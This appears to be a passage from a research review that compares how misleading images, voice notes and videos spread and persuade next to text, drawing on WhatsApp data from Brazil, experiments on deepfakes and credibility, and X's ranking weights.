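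Misleading images were thus shared more than misleading texts, and in less time. Most of the images stopped spreading within about four days, while half the texts took ten or more. This is the best evidence in the WhatsApp data that false pictures spread faster than false text, but it rests on 154 items from one election, and neither team set out to compare the two. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with recent data from WhatsApp, Telegram or the short-video app Kwai.

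### Voice notes

Maros, Almeida and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Use of Audio Messages in WhatsApp Groups*, used the same collection to study audio, extending the election period to October 28. They found 28,593 audio messages in 330 groups during the campaign and 5,780 in 117 groups during the strike. Using software that compares the sound of recordings, they identified 8,505 distinct recordings among the campaign messages. People shared each one 3.4 times on average, and the most popular one 270 times. The average length was about two minutes.

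Maros and colleagues concluded that audio spreads more slowly than text and stops circulating sooner, perhaps because listening takes more effort than reading. About 20% of re-shares of a recording came within six minutes of the previous share, and roughly 60% came within three hours. Half of the recordings stopped circulating within a day during the strike and within two days during the campaign, although about 20% circulated for more than ten days.

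The figures for text give some support to the claim that audio spreads more slowly. Ordinary texts reached the 20% mark in three minutes, compared with six for audio. But the texts included advertisements that spammers posted repeatedly, which would shorten the gaps between posts. Whether audio dies out sooner depends on which texts it is compared with. Audio was shorter-lived than misleading texts, but its lifespan was much like that of ordinary texts, most of which vanished within a day and fewer than 20% of which lasted more than ten days.

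The effort of listening is a plausible reason for a delay of a few minutes. Two minutes of speech is around 300 words, which most adults can read in little more than a minute. People may also have to wait until they can play a recording without disturbing anyone. The evidence for this is thin, though. If effort mattered much, people should share long recordings less, but Maros and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a recording's length and its number of shares.

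The audio category also includes songs. About 17% of the distinct recordings from the campaign were music, much of it election jingles. In *Uma análise de mensagens de áudio compartilhadas em grupos do WhatsApp*, a master's thesis on the same data, Maros (2020) separated music from speech. Half of the re-shares of speech came within an hour, while half of those of music came within five hours. The more likely reason is that a jingle is still as usable a week later, whereas a report of a roadblock is not. Maros suggests that music is slower because the clips are longer, at 182 seconds on average against 122 for speech, but one extra minute of listening can hardly explain a four-hour difference. Spoken voice notes therefore spread faster than the figures for all audio suggest.

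The effort of listening would slow the spread of fake audio, but it would slow genuine recordings too, since people have to play either kind to find out what is in it. A cloned voice would spread faster than an ordinary voice note only if people found the contents more worth passing on. The Brazilian data cannot be used to test this because they predate cheap voice cloning, but they do contain a forerunner. One misleading text urged people to listen to a recording of Father Marcelo Rossi, a popular priest, supporting the candidate Jair Bolsonaro. The recording was false. The researchers counted the message as text, though its purpose was to get people to play the audio.

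### Misleading voice notes

Maros and colleagues transcribed the recordings automatically, compared the transcripts with fact-checked claims and examined the 300 closest matches by hand, which identified 100 misleading recordings. These reached 9.46 groups on average, compared with 2.51 for unchecked audio, and 13.51 different users shared them, compared with 2.95. They describe the first difference as "376% more groups", but 9.46 is 3.8 times 2.51, or 277% more. As with images, claims that fact-checkers had examined were probably popular to begin with.

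According to the thesis, half of the re-shares of misleading audio came within 40 minutes, compared with 65 minutes for unchecked audio. Misleading recordings also stayed around longer. Three-quarters of them were gone after 31 days, compared with seven days for unchecked recordings.

Misleading audio spread about as fast as misleading images, or slightly faster: 65% of its re-shares came within 100 minutes, compared with the 60% that Resende and colleagues reported for images. Maros writes that misleading images spread "a lot faster" than misleading audio, but gives the image figure as 80%. Among unchecked items, audio reached half of its re-shares in 65 minutes, while images had reached only 40% after 100 minutes. Audio may be slower than text, but these data give no reason to think that it is slower than images.

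*Audio misinformation on WhatsApp* (2022) analysed 35 misleading voice notes from Lebanon. The speakers typically introduced themselves as an eyewitness, an expert or an insider before giving the false information. A third of the notes included an explicit call to action. Maros found something similar when 25 volunteers rated 50 misleading and 50 unchecked recordings. They heard some call to action in the misleading recordings 72% of the time, compared with 32% for the unchecked ones, and noted that some speakers posed as a nurse or a member of the military.

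Asking listeners to forward a voice note helps it spread, but misleading texts in the Brazilian groups often included the same request, with phrases such as "please share", so it cannot explain a difference between audio and text. The Lebanese notes also show that a misleading recording has little need for a famous voice. When an unknown speaker claims to work at a hospital, listeners have no real voice to compare the recording with, so cloning would add nothing.

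### How long images last and how far forwarding limits slow them

WhatsApp can slow the spread of all messages by making forwarding harder, because people have to pass each one on. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, estimated how much this helps. They first tracked images in public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections. About 80% of the images that appeared in at least two groups lasted no more than two days.

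This is shorter than in the study by Resende and colleagues, where more than 30% of images lasted over 100 hours. Resende and colleagues looked for repeat appearances over six months, compared with two and a half for Melo and colleagues, and a longer search will catch more late reappearances. The gaps between shares also varied by country, with more than half lasting ten minutes or less in India, compared with 20% in Brazil and Indonesia. The researchers attributed this to automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups, so the short gaps there may not reflect how quickly people choose to forward things.

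Melo and colleagues then simulated a false message spreading through the network of groups, using a model from epidemiology. One randomly chosen user sends the message to a limited number of groups, exposing all their members. Each exposed person has a fixed chance of sharing it, also with a limited number of groups. The process repeats until everybody has shared the message or it stops spreading.

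The researchers compared limits of five, 20 and 256 groups. Lower limits slowed the spread by about a factor of ten, however shareable the message was. According to the paper's conclusion, a limit of five delayed the spread by up to a factor of 100 compared with a limit of 256. The limits did not stop a highly shareable message from reaching almost everybody in the connected groups.

That last result partly follows from the model's assumption that messages never expire, which means a delay only postpones the outcome. In a second version, messages expired after a set number of rounds. With a limit of five and a 10% chance of sharing, a message that lasted 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all of them. A delay is therefore most useful against messages that people lose interest in quickly, as they seem to do with most images on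 WhatsApp.

A third version of the simulation converted rounds into minutes, using the gaps observed between shares of real images. In India, 60% of users had seen the message within 200 minutes. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to reach 80%. The speed depended heavily on the network and on spam in the Indian groups. The forwarding limit in all three versions would apply equally to a text, a picture or a voice note.

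### Turning off media downloads

Researchers have also studied the role of images, audio and video by testing what people miss without them. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, a study of more than 700 WhatsApp users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) randomly chose some users to switch off automatic media downloads for three weeks. They paid this group to leave images, videos and audio unopened, and monitored whether they complied. After the vote, participants saw four true and four false headlines and said whether they had come across each one before and whether they believed it.

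According to *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps Reduce...*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University research center behind the experiment, recall of false rumors fell by 0.38 standard deviations among people who went without images and video on messaging apps. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in that group recalled fewer rumors than about 65% of those who kept images and video. Recall of true news fell by much less.

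The difference may exist because false rumors depend more on media than true news does. Or it may be that people who missed a true story on WhatsApp could still see it on television or a news site, while a false rumor had fewer other ways to reach them. Either way, media files were an important route for false rumors to reach these users. The experiment did not measure how fast the rumors traveled, and it removed images, video and audio together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

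On average, seeing fewer rumors did not make people better at judging them. Participants who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day did become better at identifying false rumors, but those who had rarely received any became worse. The frequent recipients may have been seeing the same rumors so often that a break made the rumors less familiar and less convincing. The others had seen few rumors to begin with, and may have missed some of the news or corrections that would have helped them. These explanations are guesses, and Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, describe the study as low-powered, which makes the subgroup results especially uncertain.

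Ventura and Tucker also report a larger experiment around the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, with a final sample of 2,220. For four weeks, some participants avoided media on WhatsApp and others limited themselves to five minutes a day on the app. As in the smaller experiment, exposure to both false rumors and true news fell, but participants were no better at telling them apart.

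## Whether people believe images, audio and video more than text

If people find a picture or recording more convincing than a written claim, they may be more willing to share it. That could help explain why misleading posts with images and videos get more reposts on X.

Experiments on credibility measure at least three things: whether people believe an event happened, whether a message persuades them of a view, and whether they notice that a recording is fake. Results on these measures can differ. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?* (2021), MIT professor David Rand gives the example of a stain remover advertisement, whose viewers may believe the stain came out of the shirt but still not want to buy the product.

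### The realism rule of thumb

The usual argument for "seeing is believing" comes from *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a theory of how a medium's technology affects trust in its content. People online see far more than they can check, so they rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting experts. Under the "realism heuristic", they trust audio and video more than text because recordings look and sound like the real world. A written account leaves room for error and deception because a writer has to put the scene into words and a reader has to picture it from them, while a recording seems to skip both steps.

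Sundar also describes evidence against this rule. In several studies, college students rated text, or text with pictures, more favorably than audio or video. Most of the material was news or educational content, and Sundar suggests that the students associated text with newspapers, which are reputed to edit more strictly than broadcasters. Elaborate media can also distract people or seem flashy and insubstantial. The theory has so many rules that it can fit almost any result, so it doesn't establish that video is more credible.

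The realism rule also fits some kinds of misinformation better than others. Someone who sees a genuine video of an explosion is right to conclude that one happened. If the caption names the wrong country, the viewer goes wrong by trusting the caption, which is text.

### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make a claim seem truer even when it provides no evidence for the claim. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed 92 students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities, half of them little known. Half of the names came with a photograph of the celebrity at work. Some students had three seconds to decide whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true, and others judged the claim "This famous person is dead".

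The photographs made students more inclined to answer "true", whether the claim was that a celebrity was alive or that the celebrity was dead. For example, a picture of a politician at a podium could make either claim about him seem more likely. The effect was clear only for little-known celebrities. The researchers got similar results from 48 students in Canada, and from 70 students who judged trivia such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches" with or without a photograph of macadamia nuts. In the trivia experiment, the effect was clear only for difficult questions.

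The photographs accounted for 5% of the otherwise unexplained variation (partial eta squared) in the first experiment, 19% in the Canadian one and 9% in the trivia one. These effects range from small to fairly large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the samples were small.

In a fourth experiment, with 54 students, Newman and colleagues replaced some photographs with short descriptions of them, such as "white male; short brown straight hair; political leader; podium". The descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did, although such a small experiment could easily miss a moderate difference. The effect therefore does not seem to depend on people's trust in photographs. Newman and colleagues suggest that any related detail makes it easier to imagine that a claim is true, and people then mistake what they have imagined for evidence. If so, adding vivid details to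 a false text might raise belief in it as much as adding a picture.

*The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that the effect lasts longer than the few seconds it takes to make a judgment. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, replicated it several times but found that it depends on the setting in which people judge the claims. In the 2012 experiments, every student saw some claims with photographs and others without, a contrast people don't get when scrolling through a feed where nearly every post has a picture.

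### Genuine videos and their transcripts

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans. One study used 48 political advertisements and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each of three or four messages, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or get no information. They then answered questions on five-point scales.

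The differences between video and transcript, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Importance of the topic | 0.04 | Not measured |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 would mean that the average viewer had a stronger belief than about 60% of readers. For agreement, a difference of 0.08 corresponds to about 53%, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference. Across the 72 clips, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

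Reading a transcript also persuaded people, raising agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the Covid-19 clips compared with getting no information. Adding the advantage of video gives totals of about 0.15 and 0.25, so roughly half of a video's effect on opinions came from information that was also in the transcript. The advantage of video may be even smaller outside the experiment, because people who want to persuade readers write articles, which are probably more compelling than a description of a clip.

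The main limitation for misinformation is that every clip was genuine. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, participants rated how strongly they believed that he had called for free tuition at public colleges. He had, so the people who were more confident after watching the video were also more accurate. The result would be worrying if it carried over to deepfakes that falsely show somebody saying something. It is less relevant to miscaptioned media, where the recorded event really happened.

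### False claims with and without images or video

In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans made-up news articles with false claims on two topics. One article claimed that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that vanished in 2014. The other reported a peace deal between the presidents of Russia and Ukraine. Participants saw the claims as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real but miscaptioned video.

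For MH370, people found the three formats equally credible, and all less credible than accurate articles. For Ukraine, they found the miscaptioned video more credible than the text and, by a smaller margin, than the AI-generated image. Hameleers and van der Meer link this to how prominent and divisive the war was, and to the availability of plausible footage. There is plenty of real video of the two presidents, but nobody would expect to see footage of MH370 being hit. These explanations are reasonable, but two topics are too few to tell which difference between them mattered.

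The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because it compared AI-generated stills with real moving footage. The data come from December 2023, and image generators have improved a lot since, so the result for AI images is mainly of historical interest.

Other experiments with false claims have found little or no advantage for images and video. *A Picture Paints a Thousand Lies?* (Hameleers, Powell and colleagues, 2020) found that 1,404 Americans rated false posts about school shootings and refugees as slightly more credible when they had a picture. *The Alternative Truth Kept Hidden From Us* (2023), an experiment with 1,008 people in the United States and India, found that miscaptioned visuals did not make false claims about climate change more effective. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes* found in two experiments, with 874 and 733 people, that edited videos of politicians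 were no more credible than false text or still images.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) reviews earlier experiments that compared deepfakes of politicians with false text, and reports that they found no significant difference in credibility.

Researchers have studied audio less than video. Lussier-Daigneault (2025) included audio alongside video and text in a master's thesis with 533 participants, *The Effectiveness of Warnings on Multimodal Disinformation*. Lussier-Daigneault questions whether the format has much effect on credibility, at least when people also see warnings.

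### False beliefs about health

Two experiments on health found a clearer advantage for video. Lee, Hameleers and Shin (2024), in *The emotional effects of multimodal disinformation*, randomly assigned 413 people to a control group or to see false information about the flu vaccine as text, text with an image, or text with a video. The version with video increased false beliefs, partly by making people more anxious. It caused anxiety even in people who did not consider the topic very relevant to them.

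The anxiety explanation is less certain than the effect of the video. The researchers assigned the format at random but not the anxiety, so anxious participants may have differed in other ways that made them more likely to believe the claim. The explanation may also apply only to health topics, because Hameleers and van der Meer found no difference in emotional response between formats for either MH370 or Ukraine.

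Lee and Hameleers (2025), in *Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, ran an experiment with 308 Americans using the false claim that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. They attributed the claim to an invented doctor at the World Health Organization. One group read it in a Facebook post, another watched a 38-second deepfake of the doctor, and a control group saw a post about a meteor shower.

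On a seven-point scale, average agreement with statements like the false claim was 3.10 after the deepfake, 2.63 after the text and 2.41 in the control group. The text had no detectable effect. The gap between deepfake and text was about 0.27 standard deviations, close to what Wittenberg and colleagues found for belief in genuine events, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The midpoint of the scale is four, so even the deepfake group leaned toward disbelief on average.

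This experiment tested the effect of video more than the effect of AI. A research assistant recorded the interview, and software replaced her face with that of a real doctor. Participants were unlikely to recognize the doctor, so an ordinary video of an actor in a white coat might have worked just as well. Repetition could also explain some of the deepfake's effect, because the video displayed the claim on screen before the interview repeated it. The sample partly overlaps with that of Lee, Hameleers and Shin, so the two studies are not independent confirmations.

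### Noticing that a recording is fake

A video also gives people more to be suspicious of. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh and colleagues found that people were better at telling real speeches by politicians from fabricated ones when they watched videos than when they read transcripts. In an experiment designed to resemble social media, many participants commented, without being asked, on whether a speech was authentic.

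This does not contradict the finding that video is more believable, because telling real from fake is different from believing more or less overall. Suppose people judge 100 real speeches and 100 fabricated ones:

| Format | Real speeches believed | Fabricated speeches believed | Gap | All speeches believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 60 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Video | 85 | 45 | 40 | 130 |

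In this made-up example, people believe more of the videos than of the transcripts overall, but fewer of the fabricated videos than of the fabricated transcripts. A study that used only real speeches would show that video was more believable, but not that it also made fakes easier to spot.

People's ability to spot fakes depends on flaws such as lips that do not match the words or a voice that sounds wrong. In the review by Weikmann and colleagues, people often rated real videos as more credible than deepfakes, but experiments with high-quality deepfakes found no difference. Groh and colleagues found that fabricated videos were harder to identify when the voice came from text-to-speech software instead of an actor. AI video and voice cloning have improved since these experiments, so the results probably overstate how well people would detect fakes now.

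A voice note made with a cloned voice has fewer possible flaws than a deepfake video because it has no lips or face to examine. Listeners who know the real voice may still notice an odd accent or phrase.

### Fakes that change beliefs without seeming credible

People who notice that something is wrong with a video may still be influenced by its message. Weikmann and colleagues showed each of 802 Austrians one of four posts with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One post showed the original video, an interview about Christian values in Europe. The other three had a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Of these, one used the original video, one added audio from a different interview, and one used a deepfake in which she seemed to say something close to the false claim.

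Participants then rated the post's credibility, their belief that von der Leyen favored Christian refugees, and her integrity. The averages on seven-point scales were:

| Version | Credibility | False belief | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Miscaptioned | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Edited | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper gives 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but all three of its confidence intervals for that group imply 2.73, so two digits were probably swapped.)

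The deepfake was the least credible version, yet people who saw it believed the false claim more than those who saw the original, by 0.30 standard deviations. They also thought less of von der Leyen. The edited video raised the false belief by 0.44 standard deviations, which was not statistically significantly different from the effect of the more advanced deepfake.

Participants may have distrusted the recording but found the claim plausible. News organizations had reported discrimination against people of color fleeing Ukraine, which may have made the claim easier to believe. The caption could also account for much of the increase. The original video with the false caption produced about half the increase that the edited video did, although this smaller increase was not statistically significant. The experiment had no text-only group, so it cannot show how much the video added. The effect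 was also narrow, since agreement with three other false statements about refugees and the EU was no higher after the fakes than after the original.

The researchers collected these data in spring 2023, using a deepfake made with a phone app for the lip movements and a human impersonator for the voice. A better deepfake would probably have seemed more credible. It is less clear whether it would also have created more false belief, because credibility did not explain the change in belief in this experiment.

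### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared false text with other formats look inconsistent when placed side by side:

| Study | Topic | Format compared with text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hameleers and colleagues | School shootings, refugees | Picture | Slightly more credible |
| *The Alternative Truth Kept Hidden From Us* | Climate change | Miscaptioned visuals | No added effect |
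| *How persuasive are political cheapfakes* | Politicians | Edited video | No more credible |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | MH370 | AI image, miscaptioned video | No difference |
| Hameleers and van der Meer | War in Ukraine | Miscaptioned video | More credible |
| Lee and Hameleers | Cancer | Deepfake | More false belief |

Some of the variation may be due to chance. If the true advantage of video is 0.26 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 230 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Lee and Hameleers had about 100 per format, so they had roughly an even chance of finding an effect of that size. A null result from a small experiment is therefore compatible with a modest advantage, and a positive result may exaggerate the advantage.

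The results also depend on what the researchers measured. People are more likely to look for signs of deception when asked whether a post is credible than when asked whether cold water causes cancer. This could be why the deepfake of von der Leyen scored so badly on credibility but still changed a belief. Opinions on political issues are harder to change than credibility ratings or factual beliefs, since people usually have reasons for them that a single clip does not address.

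The advantage of video probably depends on the topic as well. Few people have a firm view about cold water and cancer, and Newman and colleagues found that photographs mattered most when people knew little. But video also had an advantage for the war in Ukraine, which was a familiar subject, so lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The supply of believable footage may matter more for news.

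Prior opinions seem to explain little of the difference in credibility between formats. Hameleers and van der Meer found that people prone to conspiracy theories rated the MH370 claim more credible in every format, but their outlook did not affect which format they believed most. Wittenberg and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of video did not vary consistently with party or political knowledge.

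On average, video is probably modestly better than text at convincing people that something happened, and has a smaller advantage in changing their opinions. The evidence for still images is weaker, and there is too little evidence on audio to draw a conclusion.

### How much of the extra sharing belief could explain

A simple calculation shows roughly how much a modest advantage in belief could add to sharing. If half of the people who read a false claim believe it, an increase of 0.26 standard deviations would bring that to about 60% for a video. If believers share the claim 3% of the time and everybody else 1%, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, a 10% increase. If only believers share it, sharing rises by 20%. Both increases are well below the 46% more reposts that Drolsbach and colleagues estimated for misleading posts with videos on X.

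Belief could explain more of the gap for claims few people believe. If only 10% of readers believed the text, the same increase would bring that to about 15%. Shares would then rise by half if only believers shared the claim. But people also seem to repost things they don't believe, since posts with low believability got more reposts on X than posts with medium believability.

Small differences can grow when each person who shares a claim exposes others who may share it too. This would matter most in messaging apps, where rumors pass from person to person, and less for the pictures and videos that Goel and colleagues studied on Twitter, because most of their reposts came directly from one large account's audience.

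Credibility is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that images and videos get more reposts, though it may contribute. Rand suggests in MIT News that video may catch people's attention more than text does, and so reach a wider audience without being more persuasive. Participants in these experiments had to look at whatever the researchers showed them, whereas people scrolling through a feed can ignore most of it. Pictures that make people stop scrolling could also explain why misleading posts with images on X got about 41% more reposts per impression than text posts, even if the pictures didn't make the claims more convincing.

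## Why people share misleading images, audio and video

In data from Drolsbach and colleagues, AI-generated misleading posts on X scored lower on believability than other misleading posts but got about 16% more reposts. The scores came from Gemma 3, which the researchers had told that every post was misleading, so they estimate what a general audience would accept rather than what X users thought. Still, when human coders compared pairs of posts, their judgments mostly matched the model's scores. Larger followings don't explain the extra reposts either, since the accounts behind the AI-generated posts averaged about 596,000 followers, compared with 882,000 for the others.

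People also say they would share claims they doubt. In a US survey experiment, only 15.7% of Republicans rated the headline "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests" as accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it. Sharing must therefore have causes other than belief. Such a cause can help explain why images and video get more reposts than text only if it increases sharing of images and video more than sharing of text, and some commonly suggested causes do not.

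### Attention

In late 2016, a college student invented a story about fraudulent votes for Hillary Clinton in an Ohio warehouse. Newman and Zhang report in *Truthiness* that he or she illustrated it with a stock photo found by searching for "ballot boxes", and that an estimated six million people were exposed to the claim. The photo was not evidence of fraud, but it may have made people stop scrolling. In *Misinformed by images*, a review of research on pictures and belief, Newman and Schwarz conclude that messages with images get more attention and a wider audience.

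A picture could increase sharing substantially just by getting more people to read a post. Suppose 10% of people scrolling past a text post read it, 13% read the same post with a picture, and readers are equally likely to share either version. The picture then raises sharing by 30%.

The caption on an image may also affect whether people share it. *Visual Attention and Real-World Decision Making* tracked the eye movements of 59 people while they rated how likely they would be to share 40 memes. The longer they looked at the caption, the more willing they were to share the meme, although they may have read some captions for longer because they were already thinking of sharing them.

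Fenn, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) tested whether photos still affect sharing when people have to consider every item. Participants in a simulated social media environment rated true and false general knowledge statements for belief, liking and desire to share. Related photos that provided no evidence for a statement raised all three ratings, whether the statement was true or false, according to *JARMAC Editor's Choice* (2019) from SARMAC, a society of memory researchers. Fenn and colleagues suggest that a photo makes a statement easier to process, so people believe and like it more, which makes them more willing to share it. But because all three ratings rose together, the result does not separate the effects of belief and liking on sharing.

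The effect on belief is also small and does not always appear. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found that pictures had no effect on how true statements seemed, either to 87 students in Norway or in later experiments. However, they could have missed a small effect, because they planned their samples to detect effects about twice as large as the average of 0.23 standard deviations they cite from earlier work. Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, found that images increased resharing by AI models that process pictures and text, by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news.

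### The same false story as text, audio and video

Sundar, who proposed the realism heuristic, later tested it on users of messaging apps in India. Sundar, Molina and Cho (2021) recruited 180 people in and around Delhi and Patna, half of them from rural areas. Each person saw one false story on a researcher's phone and imagined it had come from one of their WhatsApp groups.

The three stories were about rice made of plastic, a clothes salesman whom villagers took for a terrorist, and the politician Arvind Kejriwal, who appeared to be drunk. Like the Pelosi clip, the Kejriwal video had a slowed soundtrack that made him seem to slur his words. The researchers turned each video into an audio version and a written one, and assigned people to a format. The averages on seven-point scales were:

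| Rating | Video | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 4.58 | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| Willingness to share with family | 4.37 | 3.65 | 3.58 |

Audio scored about the same as text on sharing, and video scored higher than both. For sharing with family, video scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher than text. This result is fragile because the effect of format was barely statistically significant for family (p = 0.047) and narrowly missed significance for friends and for other people (p = 0.06 for each). A joint test of all three audiences found no significant effect (p = 0.34).

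The choice of story accounted for 23% of the otherwise unexplained variation in willingness to share with family, compared with 4% for format. These figures are rough because there were only three stories, but they suggest that what a message claims affects sharing more than whether it comes as a video.

People who considered the issue important found the text and audio versions more credible than the video and were more willing to share them. Only people with little interest in the issue responded more strongly to video. This comparison is less reliable than it would be if participants had rated the issue's importance before seeing the story. They rated it afterward, and those who believed the story probably rated the issue as more important. The effect of video did not differ detectably between rural and urban participants.

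This experiment is weak evidence that anything other than belief causes people to share. Credibility and willingness to share had a correlation of 0.75, so video may have increased sharing mainly by making the stories more believable. When asked about their motives, more than 60% of participants said they would share the story to raise awareness.

### Warnings, emotion and jokes

People don't need to be sure a warning is true to forward it. If a parent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a food is poisonous, telling the family may seem worth the minor trouble of a false alarm. A picture or a frightened voice could strengthen this motive by making the danger feel closer. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a theory that images stir emotion more than text does, and that anxious people look for more information, while angry people process it in a biased way and are more ready to act.

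The experiments on belief gave mixed support for the first part of this theory, since video stirred more emotion than text about the flu vaccine but not about MH370 or Ukraine. Emotional posts do get more reposts on X. In the model by Drolsbach and colleagues, misleading posts with a negative tone got 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones, and those with a positive tone got about 14% more. Posts that Gemma 3 rated as more harmful also got more reposts but fewer likes, which would fit with people passing on alarming claims they don't want to "like".

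But tone does not explain why AI-generated posts did well. Only 61% of them were negative, compared with 72% of other misleading posts, and a larger share were neutral. By the model's estimates, this difference should have reduced their reposts by about 2%. However, "positive" and "negative" are crude labels, and an astonishing picture may excite people more than a mildly cheerful one even if both are labelled positive.

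Entertainment is a more plausible reason for sharing, because people can enjoy a fake picture without believing it. Satirical posts got more reposts and likes. Posts about entertainment got more likes and impressions, but the researchers do not report a clear increase in reposts. Amusement may therefore explain the extra likes on AI-generated posts better than the extra reposts. The 16% advantage in reposts also remains after adjusting for tone and topic. Drolsbach and colleagues suggest novelty and visual realism as possible reasons, but their data cannot test either.

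### Forwarding, lost sources and language

Ease of forwarding helps explain why rumors spread on messaging apps, but not why one format would spread more than another, because forwarding a video in WhatsApp takes the same few taps as forwarding a paragraph. Text tends to be more practical, since video files use more data and storage and voice notes take effort to listen to.

Saved files lose information about where they came from. If someone downloads a video from X and uploads it to WhatsApp, the new viewers don't see the original account, the date, the replies or any Community Note. This can make a false claim more believable if its source had a bad reputation. Nadarevic and colleagues describe earlier research in which people were less likely to accept information from a low-credibility source than from an unknown one. They also describe an experiment in which participants who had forgotten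 where a claim came from rated claims from untrustworthy sources as truer than new claims.

Nadarevic and colleagues found that people rated statements from credible sources as truer than statements with no source. Removing a news agency's name from its footage can therefore make the footage less believable, while removing a known hoaxer's name can make it more believable. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports that showing people how credible a source is reduced their engagement with misinformation. Every post in that experiment had an image, so it cannot show whether removing the source matters more for images than for text.

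Text also loses its source when people copy and paste it. Recordings may lose less credibility than text when this happens, because viewers can feel they are seeing the event themselves. In voice notes, speakers often make up for the missing source, as in the Lebanese recordings, where they introduced themselves as eyewitnesses or insiders. Both ideas are plausible, but a direct test would have to compare matched texts and recordings with their sources removed.

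Pictures can also cross language barriers, which is a reasonable guess at why people share them, although there is little evidence for it. Anyone can give a photograph of a burning building a new caption in another language. This would help miscaptioned media in particular, since people can reuse the same picture with a different false claim. A voice note in Portuguese, by contrast, means little to someone who speaks only Hindi. Drolsbach and colleagues studied posts in more than 50 languages, with about half the posts in English, but did not examine whether posts with images reached more language groups.

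### How X ranks images and video

On X, a ranking system determines much of what people see and can therefore share. Misleading AI-generated posts got 40% more impressions on average than other misleading posts, even though the accounts that posted them had about a third fewer followers. Recommendations to non-followers could partly explain this, as could reposts.

X has published code for its For You feed. For each post, a model predicts how likely a particular user is to take each of about 60 actions, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction p by a weight w and adds the results, before making further adjustments:

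score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an anonymous blog post, says X released its algorithm's current weights in early August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and 0.004 for each second of viewing. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, watching a video and expanding a photo also count in a post's favor, although very short videos get no credit for views.

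The size of any advantage video has over text is unknown. JOPR does not discuss the weight for watching a video, and the weight alone would not be enough to calculate the advantage, which also depends on what the model predicts for real posts.

Viewing time could favor video even if the model gives video no special weight. If the model predicts that a user will spend 30 seconds on a video and five on a text post, the video gains 0.10 more from viewing time. A 20-percentage-point higher chance of a like would add the same amount, but so would a chance of a reply only two points higher, so a provocative text post could easily make up the difference. JOPR warns against treating such sums as exchange rates, since the real contributions depend on how the model scales its predictions.

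Drolsbach and colleagues studied posts from between 2023 and early 2025, when the weights may have been quite different. OpenTweet, a software vendor, lists the weights that Twitter published in 2023 as 0.5 for a like and 0.005 for watching half of a video. With those weights, a user who was certain to watch half of a video would raise a post's score only as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a like. Such a small weight can hardly explain why misleading posts with videos got more impressions than those without media. Videos could still have increased impressions indirectly, by attracting more likes and replies.

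These weights may have changed since. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that platforms often change their weights, and that Twitter had already updated the published file once. According to the developer blog nisalrenuja, the May 2026 version of the code let X change the weights without releasing new software. Çelebi (2026), in *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*, reports that some researchers consider the code X published in January incomplete. An independent audit would have to read the formula and also record what real users see.

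Nieman Lab (2020) describes a study of 8,606 players of Fakey, a game that imitates a social media feed. Players shared questionable content more readily, and checked it less, the more engagement it seemed to have. If a picture brings a post early likes, the like count may encourage more people to share it.

Ranking cannot be the whole explanation, because misleading images got more shares than misleading texts in the Brazilian WhatsApp groups, and WhatsApp does not rank messages. However, the images and texts were not closely matched.

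### Dramatic events produce more footage

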